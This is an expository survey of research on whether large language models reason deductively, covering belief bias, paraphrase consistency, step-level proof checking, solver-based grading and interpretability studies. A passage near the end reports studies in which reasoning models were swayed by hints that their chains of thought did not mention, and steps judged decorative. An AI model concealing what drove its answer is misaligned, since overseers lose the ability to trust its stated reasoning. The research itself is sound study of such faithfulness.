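CosmicAI, an American research institute for AI in astronomy, supported the work and summarized it on November 16, 2026, in *Exploring the question "Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning…"*. According to the summary, only Gemini 2.5 Pro performed reliably across the study's three tasks, and even it failed on more complex programs. "Reliably" is a generous description, because the model was entirely correct at most 35% of the time when writing out every step of an execution. On large, randomly generated programs, its score fell from 69% with the usual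 meanings to 39% with swapped ones. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

### Does sensitivity to content rule out deduction?

If a model's answers change with the subject matter, something other than logical form is influencing them, but form may still have an influence too. People, for example, show belief bias and can still follow a proof.

Comparing models' mistakes with people's is of limited use, because models learn from human writing and could reproduce human mistakes without human reasoning ability. It's better to ask how much of a model's behavior content can explain. A model that judged syllogisms purely by plausibility would get every one wrong where plausibility and logic conflict. Kimi K2 got 92% of these right, so logic must have determined most of its answers, even though it was more accurate when plausibility helped. Llama 3.3 70B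 got only 54% right, so the evidence that it used deduction is weak.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2026) reports that models' internal representations of validity and plausibility overlap, and that the relation between the two representations predicts how strongly content affects each model's answers. Separating them reduced content effects and made the models more accurate. If the models had relied on plausibility alone, removing its influence should have made them less accurate.

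Tang and colleagues' result with the rules removed raises a different problem, which is that a high score on familiar material may not show whether a model used the premises. The result doesn't show that GPT-4 was biased or unable to deduce. Something similar may be true outside deduction. *LINGOLY-TOO* disguises the languages in puzzles from linguistics competitions but keeps the solution steps, and it also concludes that models use shortcuts on the original puzzles.

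### Does an instruction to ignore prior knowledge help?

Most of these experiments told the models what to rely on, but such instructions don't reliably remove the effect. Poddar and colleagues' prompt defines a correct syllogism as one whose conclusion follows from the premises, and some bias remained. Thimmaiah and colleagues told models to use only the rules provided, and for one task added that they should not rely on "general programming knowledge". Most models still used the usual meanings at least some of the time.

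Telling a model to follow the given rules may still reduce its reliance on prior knowledge, but none of these studies, nor the one on JustLogic, ran the same questions with and without that instruction. The wording could also matter. Thimmaiah and colleagues' printed prompts don't plainly warn that familiar operators have changed their meanings, so a model has to work this out from dozens of formal rules. A statement such as "In this language, + means subtraction" might work much better than a general instruction to follow the rules.

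An experimenter can find out whether the line "use no other knowledge" reduces belief bias in a particular model by running plausible and implausible versions of the same arguments, each with and without the line. The experimenter should compare accuracy on the two versions separately for True, False and Unknown, so that a preference for one answer isn't mistaken for belief bias. The line works if the accuracy gap between the versions is smaller when the line is present.

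If the gap remains, a program can replace the names and properties with neutral labels before the model sees them, and restore the original words afterwards. This removes the familiar content that could sway the model's answer, rather than relying on an instruction to ignore it. As in a translation for a solver, the labels must preserve any link between words such as "loud" and "quiet".

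## Changing the wording, the length and the premises

Other edits keep a question's subject matter but change its wording, its length or its premises. In the context about Anne and Ben, some of these edits should leave every answer alone, and others should change at least one:

| Edit to the context | Anne is patient | Anne is loud | Anne is a teacher | Ben is kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | True | False | Unknown | False |
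| Shuffle the sentences | True | False | Unknown | False |
| "No patient person is loud" becomes "No loud person is patient" | True | False | Unknown | False |
| Add "Every baker is cheerful" | True | False | Unknown | False |
| "Every teacher is patient" becomes "Every patient person is a teacher" | True | False | True | False |
| "All kind people are patient" becomes "No kind people are patient" | False | Unknown | False | Unknown |
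| Remove "Ben is loud" | True | False | Unknown | Unknown |

Reversing the rule about teachers changes the answers, even though it looks as harmless as reversing the rule about loud people. The reversed rule implies that Anne is a teacher. It also changes "Ben is a teacher" from False to Unknown, because Ben's lack of patience no longer rules it out.

Some mistakes can be detected without knowing the right answer. Adding a premise can change the correct answer from Unknown to True or False, but not from True or False to Unknown. If a model's answer changes from True to Unknown after a premise is added, at least one of its two answers is wrong.

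### Scoring both versions together

Suppose a model gets 80% of the original questions right and 80% of the reworded ones. It may have got the same 80% right both times, or it may have got both versions right for only 60% of the questions. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tell these cases apart by sorting the pairs. R is the share with both versions right, D the share with both wrong, and U the share with exactly one right. For yes-or-no questions:

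- R + D + U = 1
- average accuracy = R + U/2
- agreement between the versions = R + D

Agreement is not enough by itself, because a model that always answers yes agrees with itself perfectly.

Jiang and Zhai's questions describe people standing in a line, in sentences like "James is in front of Andrew" that appear in random order. The model has to say whether one person is in front of another. A second version of each question turns some sentences around, so that "James is in front of Andrew" becomes "Andrew is behind James", and shuffles them all again. The answer stays the same. They gave six models 200 pairs of questions at each of nine sizes, from 4 names to 1,024, with thinking turned off or set to its minimum.

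With 1,024 names, GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the original questions right and 68.5% of the rewritten ones. Among pairs with two readable answers, it got both versions right in 56.8% and exactly one right in 32.7%. With four names, it got both right 97.0% of the time.

The 56.8% doesn't show that the rewording caused the mistakes. If GPT-4.1's mistakes on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right about 53% of the time anyway. A better check is to send the original prompt twice and see how often the answer changes by itself. Jiang and Zhai did this for all nine sizes together, and also separated the effects of order and wording. These are the percentages of answers that matched the answer to the original prompt:

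| Second prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 96.4 | 93.7 |
| Sentences shuffled | 92.6 | 91.1 |
| Half the sentences turned around | 89.9 | 85.5 |
| All the sentences turned around | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| All turned around and shuffled | 79.7 | 81.2 |

Shuffling had a small effect and rewording a larger one. Overall accuracy can stay similar even when such changes affect which questions a model answers correctly. GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the originals and 72.0% on the rewritten versions, but got both versions right in only 54.6% of pairs. It got only the original right in 278 pairs and only the rewritten version right in 314, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

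The choice of relation also mattered. When "left" and "right" replaced "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the originals fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered yes to 78% of them, though yes was correct for only half.

### A shortcut in the ordering questions

Jiang and Zhai point out that the number of names doesn't measure the number of inferences. The question is always about the two people at the ends of the line, and each of them appears in only one sentence. If Heather is at one end and in front of Charles, she must be first. A model can therefore answer by finding one sentence among 1,023, without working out the order.

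Paired versions of a question reveal a shortcut only if the edit between them stops the shortcut from working. An earlier form of the test listed the names in their correct order at the top of both prompts. After training on such questions, Qwen3.5-9B scored at least 99% on both versions at every size up to 2,048 names. When the researchers shuffled the list, it scored 62.3% and 66.1%.

A smaller test in the same paper is closer to the questions about Anne and Ben. Models must decide whether a conclusion follows from if-then rules about invented words. The original version writes the rules as "If a and b, then c", and the reworded version as "c holds whenever a and b hold". GPT-4.1 got both versions right in 90.0% of pairs with 4 rules and 36.0% with 32. On the original version with 32 rules, all eight models scored within four points of chance. Jiang and Zhai didn't repeat identical prompts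 in this test, so it's unclear how much the change in wording contributed.

Training can improve a model's consistency on identical prompts more than its consistency on reworded ones. Reinforcement learning on other kinds of ordering raised Qwen3.5-9B's agreement on identical prompts from 64.8% to 93.7%, but its agreement between original and rewritten prompts only from 57.3% to 73.3%.

### GPT-5.4 at four levels of effort

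Jiang and Zhai also tested GPT-5.4 at four thinking-effort settings. To get the last column, add the other three percentages, subtract 100 and halve the result:

| Names | Effort | Original right | Rewritten right | Same answer | Both right (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1,024 | None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 79.2 | 69 |
| 4 to 1,024 | Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 95 |
| 4 to 1,024 | Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 98 |
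| 4 to 1,024 | High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99 |
| 2,048 | None | 67.0 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 48 |
| 2,048 | Low | 64.5 | 53.0 | 82.5 | 50 |
| 2,048 | Medium | 85.0 | 61.5 | 68.5 | 58 |
| 2,048 | High | 94.0 | 65.0 | 67.0 | 63 |

Moving from no thinking to low effort raised accuracy on the originals by 20.6 points. Agreement stayed nearly perfect up to 1,024 names at medium and high effort, but fell to 78.0% at that size at low effort.

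Thinking also removed most of the effect of wording in this range. With thinking off, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer 90.3% of the time when the prompts were identical and 79.2% of the time across the two versions. At medium effort, the figures were 98.8% and 98.4%.

At 2,048 names, GPT-5.4 at high effort got 94.0% of the originals right but only 65.0% of the rewritten versions, and no answer reached the output limit. Its answers to the two versions agreed most often at low effort at this size, but only because it got both wrong in about a third of the pairs.

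The largest condition also uses a different pattern of rewording. Up to 1,024 names, the program turned around one continuous block of sentences at the back of the line, so the sentence about the person at the front nearly always kept its original form. At 2,048, every sentence had an even chance of being turned around. This scattered pattern seems to be harder, since with thinking off it lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on the smaller rewritten orderings from 82.6% to 74.9%. The 65.0% at 2,048 names may therefore reflect the new pattern as well as the length. The originals seem to have kept the same form, so their fall to 94.0% is better evidence for an effect of length.

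### Rewording True, False and Unknown questions

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, used paired versions for questions with all three answers. They took questions from FOLIO and two similar sets, applied one of 20 logic-preserving edits to the formulas, and translated the result back into English. The percentages come from 3,091 pairs, with a prompt that asked for steps but gave no examples:

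| Model | Original right | Both right | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.5 | 61.0 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.3 | 56.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 72.4 | 56.7 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 69.9 | 55.7 | 24.7 |
| o4-mini | 69.4 | 56.2 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | 65.4 | 52.4 | 25.4 |

Reordering or repeating premises, or adding irrelevant ones, changed 16.3% of answers on average. Rewriting the rules changed 24.8%, renaming the symbols 33.1%, and rewording the conclusion 33.8%.

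Poor translations could explain some of the changed answers, though Zhou and colleagues attributed only five of the 360 they examined to the translation or the reading of the answer. People checked only the 54 cases that GPT-5.4 had flagged, so they would have missed any bad translation it overlooked. The figures also include any variation that would occur if the same prompt were repeated.

Asking DeepSeek Reasoner for steps raised the share of pairs in which it answered both versions correctly, from 49.9% to 56.7%, but also the share in which its answer changed, from 20.7% to 29.4%. Without the request, its answers were more consistent partly because it often gave the same wrong answer to both versions.

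A prompt with worked examples helped more, raising DeepSeek Reasoner to 69.8%, and was the best of four prompts for five of the six models. It raised o4-mini from 55.3% to 67.6%, although OpenAI suggests trying such models without examples first. The examples may have clarified the three labels as well as the reasoning.

In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewrote the rules in more awkward but logically equivalent wording. One of their patterns would turn "All kind people are patient" into "Everyone is either not kind or patient". The rewriting changed 21.1% to 37.5% of the answers from o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B, about 20 points more than repeating the original prompt did. Explaining the equivalences in the prompt barely helped. Gemini's accuracy on the rewritten questions rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, and Qwen's fell from 66.9% to 66.1%.

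Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that the models failed to recognize equivalent rules and that difficulty was not the main cause of their mistakes. When they compared two rewritten versions, o3 went from right to wrong in 12.5% of cases and from wrong to right in 10.8%. But two equally difficult versions would produce similar rates in both directions even if difficulty caused every mistake. They also measured run-to-run variation on the original questions, though answers to harder questions may vary more. The results show that replacing rules with awkward equivalents causes many errors, but they don't establish why.

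*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) reports that the order of statements had significant effects on reasoning models in every family of problems it tested, all of which ask whether a set of conditions can hold together. In one family, shuffling the statements improved performance, perhaps because it broke up misleading groups of them.

### Irrelevant sentences and negated premises

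*Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo, 2025) compared three methods: answering directly, writing a chain of thought, and translating the question into formulas for a theorem prover. It used 520 yes-or-no questions from the LogicBench test set and seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B.

They put three kinds of irrelevant sentence before the context:

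- **Encyclopedic:** facts from Wikipedia.
- **Logical:** premises from FOLIO, such as "All dresses are clothes".
- **Tautological:** empty truths such as "True is not false".

They also negated part of a premise, so that "All men are mortal" might become "All men are immortal". This gives the original and seven variants, since each version has either no noise or one of the three kinds, with or without a negated premise.

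Noise hardly affected the accuracy of the direct answers or the chains of thought, which stayed at 73 to 74% on average. The prompts may partly explain this, because they warned that parts of the context might be irrelevant and showed examples. The translation method lost 4 to 11 points, mainly because models tried to translate the noise and wrote formulas that didn't run. With logical noise, the share of GPT-4o-mini's translations that ran fell from 98% to 74%. A random guess replaced each failed translation, so much of the loss reflects faulty notation. Error messages from the program helped models repair the notation but didn't consistently raise accuracy.

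Negating a premise lowered all three methods' accuracy by 12 to 13 points on average. Hoppe and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't override what they had learned in training, or had memorized the answers. The change in the mix of correct answers may be another cause. No was correct for 340 of the 520 original questions but for only half of the negated set, so the accuracy of a model that always answered No would fall from 65% to 50%.

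Their edits would also need new labels in a three-way test. For four of the eight argument forms they negated, the original conclusion becomes Unknown, not False. For example, if all kind people are patient, all teachers are calm, and Carla is kind or a teacher, then Carla is patient or calm. If the first premise is changed to "no kind people are patient", that conclusion no longer follows, but it may still be true. A yes-or-no question about whether the conclusion follows gets the answer No whether the conclusion is False or Unknown.

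### Chains of 128 steps and contradictory premises

In the study of sixteen open-weight models described earlier, Islam and colleagues varied one thing at a time. They first tested plain chains ("If A then B", "If B then C") of 1 to 128 steps, using random strings as names. They then fixed the chain at four steps and added up to 128 unrelated rules. Finally, they gave the models a five-step chain and a sentence that contradicted its second conclusion.

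On the 128-step chain, DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 85%, a distilled Llama 8B scored 70%, and every other model scored at least 95%. Adding unrelated rules lowered accuracy gradually. Three models fell to 80% with 128 unrelated rules, and DeepSeek-R1 14B fell to 65% with 64. Each score is based on about 20 questions, so the 95% confidence interval for the 70% score is 48% to 86%.

The right answer to every question in these two parts was True, so high scores are hard to interpret. All seven models without reasoning training scored 100% on the 128-step chain and almost zero on the contradictions, which is close to what a program that always answered True would score. Some of them made mistakes when there were many unrelated rules, so they didn't always answer True. But showing that they followed the steps would have required chains with a missing or negated link.

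The nine reasoning models labelled 7.5 to 72.5% of the contradictory contexts Indeterminate, which was scored as the correct answer. Four of the small models caught a contradiction more easily at the end of the context than at the beginning, whereas two larger ones did better when it came first. Instead of leaving Indeterminate unexplained, the prompt could offer a fourth answer, such as "Contradictory: the statements in the context cannot all be true."

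Islam and colleagues excluded questions from the accuracy figures when the prompt was too long for the model or the answer hit the output limit. This avoids counting length failures as reasoning errors, but it can leave very few answers to score. One version of Phi-4-reasoning-plus has a perfect score on the 128-step chain, but only three of its 20 answers were usable.

It helps to report accuracy both with and without unfinished answers, as with unreadable replies. With thinking on and a limit of 24,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B was right on 100.0% and 99.6% of the questions it finished in Jiang and Zhai's two versions. Counting unfinished answers as wrong lowers these scores to 87.0% and 79.1%. Both pairs of figures are needed because the questions a model fails to finish are probably harder than average.

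### Depth, width and related distractors

*QMFOL*, Zheng and colleagues' test set, controls several kinds of difficulty separately. Its logic covers properties of single things, such as being patient, but not relations, such as being taller than someone. Depth is the number of rules applied in succession, and width is the number of extra conditions and alternatives. A rule such as "Anyone who is kind and rested is patient or silent" adds two to the width. Depth and width both range from 5 to 20, compared with a depth of two for the Anne and Ben example.

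Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 at high effort scored about the same as depth and width grew. Between the easiest and hardest combinations of depth and width, Qwen3.5-27B lost 9 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking lost 13. These drops reflect the effects of both.

The distractors share terms with the real premises. For Anne and Ben, one might be "Every teacher is cheerful", which is true to the pattern of an existing rule but leads nowhere. Accuracy fell as their number grew:

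| Model | No distractors | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no thinking | 68.1 | 60.9 | 54.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 92.4 | 91.0 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no thinking | 87.7 | 73.1 | 66.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 85.9 | 79.0 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 76.7 | 62.0 | 50.3 |

Thinking made GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 much more resistant, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-32B lost many points even with it.

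Zheng and colleagues tested whether length alone was responsible by adding neutral filler about as long as the 20 distractors. Qwen3-32B scored 75.7% with the filler, almost the same as without it. The filler only repeated the words "Unimportant Content", which are easy to skip, so a long and varied document might lower the score more. Still, the result is consistent with the other studies, in which unrelated sentences had a small effect. Distractors seem to lower accuracy most when they are not obviously irrelevant.

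### What a fall with length shows

A model that follows rules can still be less accurate on longer problems. If it applies a rule correctly 99% of the time and a single mistake makes the final answer wrong, it will get about 82% of 20-step problems right and 28% of 128-step problems. Similarly, a person who can add will sometimes make mistakes when adding a long column of figures.

Limited working space can have the same effect, and GPT-5.4's large gains from thinking fit this explanation. A steady score doesn't prove deduction either, since the shortcut in the ordering questions works at any length.

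A change of answer under paraphrase is harder to explain by occasional slips if the paraphrase doesn't change the number of steps, because slips should affect identical prompts about as often as reworded ones. GPT-4.1's answer changed 3.6% of the time when the prompt was identical and 12.1% of the time when the wording and order changed. The presentation must account for most of that difference.

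A wrong answer after a change of wording needn't be a failure of inference, however. A model may misread "behind" and then reason correctly from the wrong order. An equivalent rule can also require an extra step, as when a model has to turn "Anyone who is not patient is not kind" back into "Everyone who is kind is patient". Sensitivity to wording is evidence that a model doesn't deduce reliably from any text it gets, but it doesn't show that the model never deduces.

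Sending each question four times can separate some of these possibilities: twice unchanged, once reworded, and once with a premise changed so that the answer should change. If answers to identical prompts disagree as often as answers to reworded ones, the model is unreliable on those questions, and more thinking may help. If the answer changes only when the question is reworded, it may be better to have the model restate every rule in one standard form, such as "If someone is kind, they are patient", before it answers. The version with the changed premise helps identify a model that looks consistent because it keeps giving the same answer.

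## Checking the written steps and the computation behind them

The tests so far compare final answers. When a model also writes out a derivation, a reader can check whether each line follows from the statements it relies on, uses only the given premises, and leads towards the answer. These checks are easier if the prompt numbers the premises and tells the model to write one inference per line, with the numbers of the statements used.

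Number the five sentences about Anne and Ben from 1 to 5, and suppose a model responds to the query "Ben is kind" with:

> (6) Ben is not patient. [from 2 and 4]
>
> (7) Ben is not a teacher. [from 5 and 6]
>
> (8) Loud people are usually unkind.
>
> (9) Ben is not kind. [from 2 and 8]
>
> False

| Line | Follows from the statements cited | Uses only the premises | Leads towards the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
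| 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8 | No, it cites nothing | No | No |
| 9 | No | No | It is the answer |

The model reached the right answer through an invalid derivation. "Usually" allows exceptions, so line 9 wouldn't follow even if line 8 were a premise. Citing lines 3 and 6 would have made line 9 a correct modus tollens. A grader who checks each line against the lines it cites would catch the error, but one who asks only whether each line follows from the context as a whole would accept line 9, because the context does entail that Ben is not kind.

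A derivation can establish True or False. For Unknown, the prompt should ask for two situations, one where the query is true and one where it is false, and the grader should check that every premise holds in both.

### Step scoring on PrOntoQA

In 2022, Saparov and He wrote a program that checked much the same things on PrOntoQA. It tested whether a step was valid, whether it skipped an inference, and whether it lay on the route to the answer. They use "misleading" for a valid step that leaves this route, like line 7.

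On five-step questions with invented words, about 93% of the steps by InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were valid by the strictest standard and about 6% were invalid. When a proof failed, the first mistake was usually a misleading step, which was valid but led away from the correct proof. The longer the model stayed away from that proof, the less likely it was to return. If PrOntoQA had offered Unknown as an answer, a model that had strayed from the proof might well have chosen it, as many models did on JustLogic.

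Saparov and He also compared answers with proofs across 48 experiments. Answer accuracy poorly predicted the share of correct proofs under the strictest standard, but predicted it better when they accepted skipped steps and other valid shortcuts. They conclude that answer accuracy is a suitable measure of reasoning. That may be true of averages on this test set, but it doesn't show that any particular correct answer came with a correct proof.

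PrOntoQA needs only modus ponens, so it couldn't have included "Ben is kind". *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models* (Saparov, Pang and colleagues, 2023) added five more rules, including proof by contradiction. A proof by contradiction about Ben starts by supposing that he is kind. He would then be patient, and therefore not loud. But he is loud, so he can't be kind.

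Saparov, Pang and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-3.5, with eight worked examples in each prompt. The models needed examples of proof by contradiction and proof by cases to use these forms. Without such examples, GPT-3.5 went from "Max is a tumpus or a rompus or a lempus" straight to "Max is a tumpus". The researchers also used a stricter check that counts a step only if it comes directly after one of the statements it relies on. This check would reject line 9, which relies on line 6 and premise 3 but doesn't come directly after either.

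These models are now very old, but the same kinds of argument still lead to more errors. On JustLogic, Chen and colleagues compared questions with proofs of equal size and found that accuracy was 10.4 points lower when the proof included reductio ad absurdum, 8.0 points lower when it included modus tollens, and 5.7 points higher when it included modus ponens. These are averages over models as different as Llama3-8B and GPT-5.5, so the differences may be smaller for the best models.

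### Four kinds of error

Chen and colleagues also read the chains of thought behind wrong answers on JustLogic, and describe four kinds of error:

- **Contradicting an earlier line.** OpenAI o1 wrote that it could not say whether R implies S. It then went from "M or R" to "M or S", which requires exactly that.
- **Misapplying the right form.** Llama3-70B had "either A or not B" and "not A", from which "not B" follows. It named the correct form of argument and concluded B.
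- **Choosing a form that doesn't fit,** as in Llama3-70B's misuse of modus tollens, described earlier.
- **Misreading a premise.** GPT-4o read "Some people mistakenly believe that most roses grow fairly rapidly" as leaving open whether roses do. "Mistakenly" implies that they don't.

They report that misreadings are as common as the other kinds of error, but give no counts. Misreadings are also the easiest to miss, because every later step can be valid. A grader therefore has to compare the model's restated premises with the originals before checking any inference.

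### Grading with a solver

A solver can do part of this work. *FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) uses a language model to turn a piece of reasoning into a short program that states its premises and conclusion as formulas. Z3 is then called twice, as described earlier, once with the conclusion and once with its negation.

They tried it on chains of thought whose logic people had already judged, using 120 chains from each of two question sets. The percentages show how often each method agreed with the people, counting programs that didn't run as wrong:

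| Chains answering | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with Z3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, about specific facts | 55.0 | 74.2 | 64.2 | 78.3 |
| StrategyQA, more loosely worded | 79.2 | 59.2 | 75.8 | 68.3 |

The solver helped where the language was concrete and hurt where it was vague. On StrategyQA, 28% of GPT-4o's programs failed to run, but those that ran agreed with the human judgment 83% of the time. Without the solver, the models often rejected valid reasoning, sometimes because its content was false. A language model's grades for derivations are therefore likely to show some belief bias.

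Pei and colleagues also let the model add unstated common knowledge as premises. This makes sense for everyday text, where people leave a lot out, and it accounts for part of the gains in the table. It would defeat the purpose of the question about Ben, because the model could add a stronger version of line 8 as common knowledge and the derivation would then pass.

The method also revealed errors in test sets. One FOLIO question needs the premise that Lily is a customer, which appears in the formulas but not in the English. On ProofWriter, Pei and colleagues checked every question for 200 contexts. In about a fifth of the contexts for which GPT-4o's program ran, Z3 gave a definite answer to at least one question labelled Unknown. This fits the earlier finding of six such questions in 600, since each context has 10 to 20 questions, and it shows that they are spread widely across contexts.

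### Valid steps that may not have mattered

A chain can pass all of these checks even if it played no part in producing the answer. This hardly matters for a single question, because a valid proof guarantees its conclusion however the model reached it, but it does matter for predicting how the model will do on the next question and for relying on the many replies that nobody checks. If the model chose False because of a surface cue and then wrote a proof to fit, it may answer wrongly when the cue is missing.

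Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) presents both sides of the dispute over whether written steps matter. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning text with incorrect or irrelevant text, and performance on a formal reasoning task didn't fall. A 2024 paper from New York University showed that strings of dots can sometimes replace a chain of thought. Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that the text helps a model retrieve something close to the answer from its training, much as mumbling can help a person remember.

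Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees, and says the company's model reasons "like a human would". He thinks some well-known negative results reflect a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models. Everyone the magazine interviewed accepted that findings from small open models may not carry over to the newest ones. Outsiders can't easily check, because they see only summaries of the newest models' thinking.

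The article also reports that 30 to 60% of the steps in some models' chains have almost no effect on the answer. That figure comes from Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, a paper they have since revised to include newer models. To test a step, they cut the chain off right after it, add the words "The final result is", and measure the probability of the answer that the model gave at the end of the full chain. Then they slightly change the numbers in the step and measure again. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too:

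- necessity = P(answer | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps intact, step altered)
- sufficiency = P(answer | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps altered, step altered)
- score = (|necessity| + |sufficiency|) / 2

Deductive steps rarely contain numbers, so in the Ben example one would change "Ben is not patient" to "Ben is patient". Suppose this lowers the probability of False from 0.95 to 0.91 when the earlier lines are intact, and from 0.70 to 0.40 when they aren't. The score is then (0.04 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.17. The step is hardly necessary when the earlier lines are intact, because the model can go back to the premises, but changing it has a clear effect when those lines are unreliable.

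On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Zhao and colleagues call these steps decorative. In some of them, the model appears to check its own work.

"Decorative" seems too strong for some of these steps. The test measures the answer's probability immediately after each step, so an early step can score close to zero because the answer is still a long way off, even if later steps build on it. Zhao and colleagues did find that later steps tend to score higher. When they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from finished chains, accuracy barely fell, but the remaining steps already contained results that the model may have needed the deleted ones to reach.

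Their training experiment is better evidence of padding. After training on 300 shortened chains, Nemotron3-Nano-30B used an average of 488 tokens per MATH problem instead of 732, and still got 88% right. (The paper describes this as a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction of a third.)

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point in a model's written reasoning where its answer settles. The answer often settles in a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and later steps leave its probability unchanged. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. A model that works out the answer in writing and then keeps writing would produce the same pattern, so the result casts doubt only on the later steps.

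A chain of thought can also leave out something that influenced the answer. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to wrong answers. The hints swayed the models, but their chains of thought often didn't mention the hints.

Deductive questions offer some protection against this. If the premises are consistent, no valid derivation leads to a wrong answer, so when a hint pushes a model to a wrong True or False, a complete derivation of that answer must contain a faulty line, though a hint towards the right answer may leave no trace. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that written rationales are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. That is a good reason not to treat a derivation as a record of what the model did,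 but a valid derivation is still a proof.

### Switching off the parts that choose facts and rules

Some researchers study the network itself instead of the text it writes. Today's language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which pass information from earlier words to the current one. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) looked for the heads that matter for deduction in five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

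The prompts contain worked examples in a fixed format. Each step lists the known facts, names the facts and the rule it uses, and adds the conclusion to the list. The models were least certain about which fact to use, whether to add another fact, and which rule to apply, while the rest of each step was mostly routine.

To find the heads behind each choice, Nguyen and colleagues made pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as a single fact, so that the right choice changes. They ran the model on both prompts and copied the activity of one head from the original run into the altered run. Let D be the model's preference for the original choice over the altered one, measured by the scores it computes before choosing a word. Then

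sufficiency = (D after copying − D in the altered run) / (D in the original run − D in the altered run)

A value of 1 means that copying fully restores the original preference, and 0 means no effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying the 30 most important of its 1,024 heads together restored nearly all of the preference for a fact or a rule. Copying the same share of heads did so in the other models too. For the decision to stop adding facts, copying restored roughly 60 to 85% of the preference. The heads that read the facts and rules are in earlier layers, and this function is spread more widely.

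Nguyen and colleagues then disabled about 3% of the heads, covering all three choices, and gave the models ordinary test questions. The table shows the percentage of replies that kept the format of a proof and the percentage of those that had the right answer. Guessing would score 33.3% on ProofWriter and 50% on PrOntoQA.

| Model | ProofWriter, format kept | Right among those | PrOntoQA, format kept | Right among those |
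|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.2 | 33.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| phi-4 | 99.7 | 41.0 | 99.8 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.0 | 34.5 | 15.8 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.3 | 50.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |

Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did far less damage. In one reply, the damaged phi-4 took the fact that Rex is a jompus, cited the rule "Each numpus is fruity", and concluded that Rex is a numpus. It then correctly added this conclusion to its list of known facts. The reply was laid out like a proof, with rule numbers and a running list, but its inferences were invalid.

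A model can therefore lose most of its ability to infer and still write text in the form of a proof, so the form alone is not evidence of inference. This separation was clear only in Llama-3.1-8B and phi-4, because the Qwen3 models usually lost the format too. The format check tested only whether each line matched a pattern, so Llama-3.1-8B passed it on PrOntoQA even though it repeated itself until it ran out of space and never answered. Setting a head's output to zero can also disrupt a network in ways unrelated to the head's normal function, and MMLU scores fell somewhat.

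The study also offers some evidence of deduction. Nguyen and colleagues used contexts made of random letters to find the heads, and disabling the same heads ruined performance on ProofWriter's English sentences and PrOntoQA's invented words. An undamaged model therefore seems to use some of the same heads to select facts and rules whatever the subject, and a model that only filled in a template wouldn't need them.

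### Adding a direction instead of a prompt

If a good prompt activates an ability that a model already has, researchers might be able to activate that ability without the prompt. *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (April 2026) tests a similar idea. The researchers gave models JustLogic questions with a strong prompt and a weak one, and kept the questions that a model got right only with the strong prompt. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the models' internal activity in successful runs from that in failed runs. The classifier's weights define a direction, which the researchers added to the activity in one of the model's middle layers. A refined version of the direction also drew on inductive and abductive reasoning (reasoning to a likely explanation).

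| Model | No direction added | Deductive direction | Refined direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0 | 55.2 | 56.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.9 | 57.3 | 59.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 56.1 | 57.6 | 58.4 |

Adding a direction doesn't change the model's weights or teach it any rules, so the gains fit the idea that the model already had some of the ability. But the gains are small except for Llama's, which shrinks from 6.3 to 2.5 points when the score is averaged over five randomly sampled answers.

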